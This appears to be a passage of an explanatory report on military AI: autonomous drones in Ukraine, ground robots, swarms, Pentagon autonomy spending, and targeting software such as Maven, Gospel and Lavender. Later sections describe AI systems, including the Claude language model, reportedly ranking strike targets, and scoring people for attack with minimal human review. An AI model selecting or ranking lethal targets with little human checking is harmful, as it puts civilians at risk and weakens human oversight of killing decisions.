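In April 2026, Bondar's CSIS report concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U. In July, Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper stated that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone. The two statements are compatible because they use different standards. The April report required a drone to operate without a link and select its own targets. The July paper required a machine to receive only a goal, then plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it.

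A V2U that follows a route planned by people does not meet the July paper's standard, even if it chooses which truck to hit. It would still be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The change in wording is not a retraction, because the July paper contains no new finding that weakens the case for the V2U.

Other denials are narrower than they sound. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concludes from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet combines navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. Yet one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had this capability but did not use it widely. An expert quoted by UNN thinks it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons because an operator will still guide the drone to the right area, where it will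 search for and identify the target by itself. If the drone then attacks without an operator's approval, it is an autonomous weapon by the American definition.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The best-documented case is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. The drone was a Molniya, the cheap model whose ordinary version only follows a target that a pilot has marked. According to Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware adds that Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the drone or the others in its group of about six.

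The Nvidia computer in the wreckage was a Jetson Orin, and there were no antennas. The readable files included terrain pictures for navigation and code specifying which types of object to attack. The code is surely better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the module, which Bondar called "the best proof", because the same computer can do many other things. However, the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. Nvidia could confirm only the hardware, using photographs to identify modules recovered from such drones as Jetson Orins.

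The drone did not reach the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded, killing people who were sheltering below. The software had not selected those people as its target, and the drone may have crashed before it selected any target.

How much the software had to choose is also debatable. If the target was the petrol station, a person had selected it, and the software only had to find an aim point, as some homing missiles do. The drone might then count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the target was a tank, the software had to select one from the nearby objects that matched its training. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls this partial autonomy and considers the V2U more advanced.

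Reports differ on how common these drones are. Kramer describes the guidance system as experimental. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, which relays a Ukrainian report, describes a Molniya that follows preset waypoints and then searches for a target, and says it is widely used around Zaporizhzhia. That drone had a different computer, a FlyCore FC-202, so there may be more than one version. People in the city have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

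### Ukraine's own claims

Ukraine may have been the first to use a weapon that chose and attacked targets by itself. In 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and reports that the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. According to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, there was no video feed, and Kokhanovskyy expected the drones to kill everything they found in the area. The company has not repeated the test.

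If this account is accurate, it is a clearer case than any of the Russian ones, because soldiers move, so nobody could have entered their positions in advance. But the only source is one drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kyiv has not confirmed it. With no video from the drones, even the claim that they killed anybody must come from other observers, such as the crew of a scout drone. McAuliffe also mentions reports that the drones were following a program, which raises doubts about whether they selected their own targets.

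Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister and a better-placed source, told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukraine could have hit the fuel storage using coordinates alone, so the attack on the equipment would be better evidence that the system chose its own target, particularly if the equipment was moving.

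These appear to be exceptions. Zhluktenko, the Ukrainian drone analyst, told Business Insider in August 2026 that the systems now on the battlefield still largely have a human in the loop, UNIAN reports. Small Wars Journal describes American forces, including in the war with Iran, using AI to help find and rank targets while a person makes the final decision.

### What would prove an autonomous attack

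Each kind of evidence in these cases has an innocent explanation, in the sense that a person could still have chosen the target.

| Evidence | What it supports | How a person could still have chosen the target |
|---|---|---|
| No modem, antenna or control cable | Nobody intervened after launch | By entering coordinates before launch |
| A powerful onboard computer | The drone could run recognition software | By marking the target, with the computer used for navigation or terminal guidance |
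| A network trained on certain objects | The drone could recognise those objects | By marking one of them, with the network used to keep the lock |
| Video of a drone circling and then diving | Somebody or something reacted to the scene below | By watching through a radio link |

The most convincing evidence would be a drone with no receiver hitting a vehicle that was somewhere else at launch. Neither preset coordinates nor a remote pilot could explain such a hit. Street cameras could establish when the vehicle arrived, and the wreckage could show that the drone had no receiver. Investigators would also have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which some drones trail so that a pilot can steer them without radio. None of the V2U and Molniya attacks described above clearly meets this test. The petrol stations were fixed targets, and there may have been a communications link in May 2025.

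The drone's records could settle the matter more directly. Its mission file would show whether planners had entered a particular target or only an area to search. A flight log with saved camera images would show when the software found the target, which rule it applied and what else was in view. Investigators could also run a recovered computer on new pictures to see what it selects, though this would not show what the drone did on a given day.

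Such records are hard to get. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone flying without a link may leave no operator's log or video feed, and the explosion may destroy any data stored on board. The best evidence will therefore probably come from drones that fail to explode. Ukrainian officials say that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested came down intact, and they showed reporters the remains of two.

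## How many people do robot forces still need?

Counting the people who operate a drone is often easier than finding out whether one of them chose its target. The count is also directly relevant to the fear of cheap mass killing, because a force that needs several soldiers per drone can fly only as many drones at once as it has crews.

### The crew behind one drone

An FPV strike with a single drone takes three to six people, by CSIS's count. When several drones fly together, each has its own pilot, so the crew grows with the number of drones.

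A drone crew with terminal guidance still needs a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, but it makes fewer flights. Without the software, at a hit rate of 15%, a crew needs 6.7 flights per hit on average. With it, at 75%, a crew needs 1.3. A crew of four would need about 27 person-flights per hit without the software and about five with it. Pilots also need less training. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which summarises CSIS's earlier research, reports that training on such systems takes between half an hour and a day.

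Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate branch for drones, made up 2% of the armed forces in late 2025 but accounted for 35% of the damage to Russian troops and other targets. These are their own commander's figures, from the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*. Per person, the branch did about 26 times as much damage as the rest of the armed forces. This ratio overstates the drone crews' effectiveness because a large part of any army drives lorries, treats the wounded or holds trenches, and some of those soldiers protect and supply the crews.

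### Ground robots as porters

Ukraine's ground robots are mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles. Russian drones can hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the front (RAND, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026), so large trucks have to stop well short of the trenches. Soldiers move the loads to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry them on foot (Bidochko, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). Robots now do much of this last part.

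In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, according to the President of Ukraine's *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026). Monthly figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) add up to 24,543 supply and evacuation missions for that quarter. Ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, or one every 85 seconds, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

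This is routine use at scale, but the totals don't show how often missions fail, because they include only successes. Units log each successful mission in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment, so they have good reason to log every one. A mission in which the robot hits a mine on the way out is not counted.

The national totals leave out combat and do not separate supply from evacuation. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko. A co-founder of Tencore, a manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's forces, said in July that only "a very small number" were in combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

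The evacuation figures are hard to reconcile. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, yet UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts their share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. One busy brigade alone might account for more than that. Perhaps the total behind the lower figure includes ambulance transfers between hospitals.

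More missions have so far meant more crews. Bidochko reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. Missions rose from 7,511 to 14,059 over the same period, so the average per unit went from 64 to 61. Units differ in size, so these averages are rough, but they don't suggest that each unit was getting more work out of its robots.

A robot can still save labour on a supply run. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's machines deliver up to about 200 kg in one trip. Eight soldiers would have to carry 25 kg each to match that. But a brigade must weigh this saving against the operator's time and that of the 10 to 12 people in each drone battalion's workshop.

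Evacuations take more people. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* lists a specialist who plans the route, a medic who stays in contact with the wounded soldier, operators, and engineers who help if the robot gets stuck. In a brigade that Kyiv Post visited, a scout drone always flies ahead of the robot, and FPV drones often fly overhead to attack anyone who tries to ambush it.

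RAND concludes that ground robots do not drastically reduce how many people an army needs, because people still operate them. Their main benefit is that fewer of those people are exposed to Russian drones. In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. The Modern War Institute presents the 30% as a reduction already achieved, but Bidochko describes it as the model's estimate.

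### A surrender to robots

The best-known robot mission was an attack. In the same April speech, Zelensky announced that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. The operation took place in the summer of 2025, according to the 3rd Assault Brigade's account in dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault*. Infantry had already tried twice to take the fortified dugout and failed, with losses. The brigade then sent four ground robots, each carrying 30 kg of explosives. The first blew up the entrance and forced the defenders to shelter inside. The second stopped in front of the dugout. The survivors wrote on cardboard that they were surrendering and showed it to the cameras, and aerial drones led two prisoners to the Ukrainian lines. Infantry moved in 15 to 20 minutes later.

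The robots carried out the assault without infantry, but infantry were still needed to hold the ground. There is also no sign that the robots acted on their own. According to The Decoder, people manually controlled the ground robots in a comparable operation near Lyptsi in December 2024.

A source in the company behind the dugout assault told AFP that it had carried out more than 100 attacks with ground robots by April 2026 (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine robot combat unit says it launched over 100 attacks*). Robots can also help with defence, and one from the same brigade stayed in a fighting position for over a month. Small Wars Journal, apparently describing the same case, reports that the robot had a heavy machine gun and a remote operator, with drones constantly overhead to spot targets for the operator.

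### Broken links and lost machines

An operator usually drives a ground robot by watching its camera feed over radio, a satellite link or a fibre-optic cable. According to Bidochko, robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h on routes of 15 to 20 km, so a trip can require hours of continuous attention. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 km away, an average of 2 km/h. A navigator interviewed in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* took two and a half hours to guide a robot carrying a casualty 1.7 km because the Starlink connection dropped every five metres. The navigator thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

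In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a Ukrainian officer puts the failure rate at four in five under some conditions. Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day. Few brigades can have lost that many, because Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, or about 41 a day. Losses at that rate in eight to 20 brigades would have used up the entire supply.

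Claims about the enemy's losses are even harder to use. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026). One figure may count hits and the other confirmed losses.

When robots break down, soldiers can face the danger the robots are supposed to spare them. If a battery dies or a robot gets stuck in mud, soldiers have to walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover it, according to the 33rd Mechanized Brigade's crew in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. Commanders still accept heavy losses of robots. Ukraine sent seven to rescue a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed the first six, and the seventh brought the soldier back alive.

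Software has begun to take over some of the driving. In November 2026, a Ukrainian National Guard regiment said that a robot had covered nearly 20 km on a combat mission without operator intervention, UA.News reports. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser sensor to build a 3D model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles. This method should work best on supply routes that crews use repeatedly. But the route can change after the scan if a glide bomb leaves a crater, which can be five metres deep, or a fallen tree blocks the only way through.

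According to the regiment, the software frees operators to watch for mines and drone ambushes. This makes their work easier without replacing them. Forces would need fewer operators if one person could supervise several robots, but Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally still requires another operator.

### Boats and jets

Sea drones depend on people in much the same way. CSIS includes uncrewed boats among the machines that need a continuous link to an operator. In July 2026, a Ukrainian sea drone carried a ground robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea. The robot rolled ashore and engaged targets, according to the brigade responsible. Commandos had raided the same spit in person two years earlier. No Ukrainian soldier landed in the 2026 raid, but "AI-assisted" may only mean that the software helped a remote gunner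 aim.

The most ambitious American programme in the air is for jet drones that fly with piloted fighters. The Air Force plans to have at least 500 by 2032, and General Atomics and Anduril already have production contracts, according to NewsInfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* (2026), a Russian report. Six other companies are developing the software.

People kept control of the targeting when Boeing tested a similar aircraft, the MQ-28, in Australia in December 2025. The MQ-28 shot down a jet-powered target drone with a missile. By Boeing's account, a piloted fighter shared its targeting data and the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot. The MQ-28 then flew into position and launched the missile. The test used two crewed aircraft and one uncrewed one, so it did not show that the MQ-28 saves labour.

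Drones reduce the need for people mainly when the enemy shoots an aircraft down, because a drone has no crew to rescue. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

### One operator, several drones

Armies hope to need fewer pilots by having one person direct a swarm. The operator marks the targets or an area, and software divides the work among the drones. One method compares the possible assignments, for example by the total distance the drones would fly. Suppose drone A is 2 km from one truck and 3 km from another, while drone B is 3 km from the first truck and 7 km from the second. If A takes the nearer truck, B has to fly 7 km, and together they fly 9 km. If A takes the farther one, each drone flies 3 km, for a total of 6 km. The software can also take battery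 charge and weapons into account, and it can reassign B's truck to A if the enemy shoots down B, but the operator still decides which trucks are targets.

In March 2025, CSIS judged that Ukrainian swarms were at an early experimental stage. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times in combat. They typically sent three drones, a scout and two bombers, and the largest group was eight. The company had tested up to 25. A planner, an operator and a navigator could run a mission that would otherwise take nine people. That is one person per drone on a typical mission, and a crew of the same size would handle fewer than three drones each in the largest group.

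Trials have gone much further. In 2021, one person directed a swarm of 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in an exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The drones were exploring a training site and did not face the heavy jamming of a front line. Light shows use thousands of drones, but each follows a path planned beforehand. The V2U's reported formations would need no operator during the flight if the drones do coordinate by sight.

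Robots can attack in large numbers without coordinating as a swarm. In November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed ground robots had attacked positions near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Eighteen supposedly carried anti-tank weapons, two had grenade launchers and eight were to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The channels claimed Russian troops repelled the attack. Nothing in their account suggests that the robots coordinated with one another, and each may have had its own driver.

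### What Delta leaves to people

Delta saves a different kind of labour, the work of collecting and sharing information. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and it now combines drone video with satellite data, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. It also receives data from microphones that detect the sound of drones up to 4.8 km away and report it within 12 seconds. Crews use Delta to see where friendly drones are, keep out of one another's way, share live video and exchange messages. Commanders also use it to plan and track ground-robot missions.

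If a scout crew finds a truck, an attack crew elsewhere can see the video and position in Delta without waiting for someone to relay them. People still decide whether to attack, and a pilot still flies the drone. CSIS expects such software to eventually make decisions across the whole kill chain, but for now Delta is useful for coordination. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drones, and without a shared system their crews would spend much of their time finding out what the others were doing.

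CSIS argues that American forces lack a comparable system. Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, provides a picture of the enemy but was not built to plan missions or coordinate thousands of drones. Manufacturers supply separate control software for their own models.

### A $54 billion request

The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For 2027 the administration requested roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* puts the money under a programme called Drone Dominance and gives a breakdown of $53.6 billion, in which much of the money would go to things other than autonomy. "Collaborative autonomy" would get $4.5 billion, or 8%. Uncrewed systems would get $16.9 billion, defences against drones $14.4 billion, logistics under enemy attack $13.5 billion,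 and institutional systems and personnel $4.3 billion.

Most of the money depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill. The House proposed only $60 billion through such a bill for all defence purposes, mainly munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). In the regular budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an additional $3 billion for the group.

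On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with powers like those of a military service (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two weeks later, an official said that a special-operations task force would absorb the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and help prepare the command (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*).

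The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to open by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's next steps. One is to choose a leader for the president to nominate by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

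Deliveries have been far smaller than these plans. In 2026 the department supplied US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vessels, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, a rate that would use up 1,300 drones in just over a week.

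The Pentagon also plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Using them all would take fewer people than one might expect from CSIS's crew figures, because a crew can fly another drone as soon as it loses one. If each four-person crew flew five one-way missions a day, 93 crews, or about 370 people on duty, could use up all 340,000 in two years. But flying 1,000 drones at once, with a separate crew for each, would take 4,000 people.

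## How does software choose targets, and how accurate is it?

An army that can launch thousands of drones and missiles also needs thousands of targets. Large staffs used to find them by comparing photographs, radio intercepts and lists by hand. Targeting software now does much of this work, and it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran in 2026. The software does several jobs and can fail at each one, so no single number describes its accuracy.

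### From sensor data to an approved strike

Suppose an air force is hunting for missile launchers mounted on lorries. Details vary between armies, but the work usually goes in this order.

1. Satellites and drones send pictures, radar works through cloud, and listening posts intercept radio and phone signals. The software puts all of this on one map, so an analyst can see that a suspicious signal came from the same field as a lorry in a satellite picture.
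2. A neural network like those on some drones draws a box around each possible launcher in the pictures and labels it. If the targets are people, a different program gives each person a score based on data such as phone contacts.
3. The software compares each detection with a database of known military sites and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A lorry beside a known missile store is more suspicious than one outside a supermarket.
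4. It ranks the candidates by criteria that commanders have set. A launcher that is ready to fire would normally come above an empty barracks.
5. It proposes a weapon, comparing those available by distance, fuel and time to strike. If the launcher will probably leave in 20 minutes, a jet half an hour away is useless, however good its bombs are.
6. Officers check the target, a lawyer advises on the likely consequences, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. New pictures then show the damage.

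American staffs followed roughly the same steps before they had the software, which speeds them up. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes separate teams that build the database, match targets with munitions, and write orders for the units.

Planners can list fixed targets such as bases, bridges and factories months before a war, but they have to find moving targets such as lorries and ships in recent images. An error with a fixed target is more likely to come from an old record, and an error with a moving target from the software misidentifying it.

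### What a picture can't show

Although tanks are recognizable from above, at least in good weather, a building's appearance is a poor guide to its use. A neural network can outline a building and count the cars outside, but a barracks can become a clinic without any change to the roof. Analysts have to work out who uses the building from other evidence, such as people's movements, phone signals and informants, and then keep that information up to date. American forces hit a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Intelligence staff had apparently missed that the building was no longer part of a military base, according to Defense One.

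Software that recognised every building perfectly could still put a school on a target list. The published accuracy figures for American targeting software mostly concern objects such as tanks and other vehicles, and they don't show how often the software's users are wrong about buildings.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a commercial example of the same problem from 2022, when one analyst would have needed 85 years to look through a single day's pictures from Maxar's satellites. Maven's original software only detected and labelled objects in video and pictures, as SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) explains.

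Google supplied some of the early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the Maven Smart System, which now shows users the detections on a map. By 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates it now has roughly 80,000.

Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Maven, saw the system demonstrated at an army base in North Carolina. In Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), she compares it to a phone map with coloured boxes. Yellow boxes marked possible targets, and blue ones marked schools, hospitals and friendly forces. A user can now click on a detection, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. According to the Pentagon's chief AI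 officer, this used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections from one to the next by hand.

The best evidence that Maven saves labour comes from army exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The saving is probably less than a hundredfold, because the 20 people were not in a war and the count leaves out the developers at 21 or more companies and the thousands of people who labelled training pictures. It's still a large saving for the targeting unit. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these equally, with one person per decision, they would have 72 seconds for each.

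### What the language model did

Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Reports disagree about how much it does. According to Hvylya's summary of the Washington Post's account, Maven and Claude together suggested targets in Iran, supplied coordinates, and ranked the targets by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. But according to Defense One, Claude does not directly recommend targets and mainly helps people work with Maven's other programs. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images.

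These accounts could all be true. An officer might ask in plain English which radars most threaten tomorrow's bombers. Claude could turn the question into database searches, other programs could return the sites and coordinates, and Claude could then rank them and summarise the reasons. It would not have found any of the radars, but its ranking could affect which ones the bombers hit first.

The evidence about Claude's role is limited. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) notes that it came from two unnamed sources and that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but that estimate does not measure accuracy. It is harder to measure how well software ranks targets than how well it recognizes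 tanks, because experts may disagree about which target matters most. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the model.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, with about 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson puts the total at about 6,000 after ten days, and the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. The average therefore fell to about 560 targets a day over days 2 to 10, and to about 250 a day over the following four weeks.

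CSIS describes the number of targets on the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Software can't have been the only cause, since the United States also needed enough aircraft and missiles within range. Staff had assessed most of the opening targets beforehand, so the average of one target every 86 seconds, or a thousand in 24 hours, doesn't measure how long they had to review each one. The New Indian Express, citing a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike, reports that this assessment took a matter of days, after the collapse of negotiations shortened the schedule.

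Software probably made more difference later, when planners had used most of the prepared list and had to replace targets quickly. Klare says the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Manson also expects that many targets in Iran were moving or had not been on any list before the war.

The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while journalists documented the destruction of civilian facilities. The total indicates how fast American forces could attack, but not what share of the targets the planners had identified correctly.

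### Where the 60% figure comes from

Articles about Maven often repeat that it identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, a figure that appears in the Bloomberg podcast with Manson from 28 February 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the army unit that did much of Maven's testing, could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60%. Experts told Manson that the rate could fall to 30% if there was snow or cloud in the picture, or if the software was looking for a new type of object.

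The podcast does not specify how many pictures were used, how sharp they were, or whether the soldiers and the software were given the same ones, all of which could greatly change the result. In the corps' first exercise with the system, in late 2020, the target was an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. A real tank under trees would be much harder to find.

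Earlier figures for Maven seem to contradict one another. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, states that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

Two different accuracy figures for the same software can both be right if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 90 bushes, rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its boxes (90 of 170) are wrong. A useful measure of accuracy would include both the share of real targets that the software finds and the share of its detections that are false.

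Accuracy also depends on where the software is used. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Developers collected new pictures and retrained the models, sometimes overnight, and the Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day.

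Training an algorithm might take 10,000 labelled pictures, so accuracy is likely to be lowest at the start of a war in an unfamiliar place. This matters less if the first targets are buildings that analysts have already listed, as many were in Iran.

Newer evidence is mostly about speed. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the figures it cites are for tempo and staffing. In 2025, MeriTalk reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran Maven's image recognition, had set formal criteria for evaluating such models and accredited two. Manson said in March 2026 that Maven algorithms adapted for drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Image recognition in general has improved since early 2024, so 60% is probably too low for a tank in a clear picture today. It would be risky to assume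 the same improvement in snow or cloud, or for vehicles missing from the software's training data.

### Gospel, a source of new targets

Israel used targeting software on a similar scale before the United States did. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, described a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") that recommends places to bomb. These include rocket launchers and tunnels, but also the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad.

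According to a Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished about 14 months into the Gaza war, Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social networks. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst is supposed to check each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the army's "target bank".

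Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army once created 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day in 2021. The figure of 50 can't cover every kind of target, because the army struck at least 5,266 in 2014, which would have taken more than a century to collect at that rate. Kochavi may have meant a narrower category, or only targets that analysts prepared in peacetime.

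The totals that +972 Magazine collected for five Gaza campaigns, with Klare's for Iran, allow a rough comparison.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
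| United States in Iran, 2026 | over 13,000 | 38 | over 342 |

Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021, when it already had the software, than in 2012, but the daily number rose in 2023. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value within weeks, and Gospel helped remove that limit. The army also changed what it was willing to bomb. In the first five days of the 2023 war, 1,329 of 2,687 targets were what sources called "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from better software and how much from looser rules.

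The army says these tools have reduced harm to civilians and made its work more accurate, but a former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality".

### Lavender, a score for each person

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call described a second system, Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Their report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers (republished by Progressive Hub). According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources, Lavender gave each person a score from 1 to 100, marked 37,000 people as suspects, and had a reported accuracy of 90%. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man (quoted by Longreads, 2024). They also described a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked person returned home (The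 Conversation).

The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it did not use an AI system to identify militants. That is hard to accept, because three people familiar with the systems later told the Washington Post that Lavender did estimate each person's likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The estimate rose if a person was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed phones and addresses, though civilians in a war zone may well change addresses often too.

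The Post also found that review times for recommendations from Gospel and Lavender varied more widely, from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Some soldiers reportedly attacked people without any confirmation. An internal audit found that a program for processing Arabic was less accurate than a human officer. One system could not distinguish Hamas members' use of "watermelon" as code for a bomb from references to the fruit.

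If 90% accuracy means that nine in ten of the people marked were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. The true number may be higher. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, so even if the software found all of them, 33,300 correct identifications would have to include at least 3,300 people from Islamic Jihad or other groups. Software is unlikely to find every member of a secretive organisation. The estimate of 30,000 may have been too low, or the people who checked the results may have counted a loose connection to Hamas as membership.

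### Why most people on a list can be innocent

Fighters are usually a small minority of a population, so they are hard to pick out even with software that seems accurate. In a hypothetical region of a million adults, 20,000 are fighters. A system that flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 18,000 fighters and 49,000 other people.

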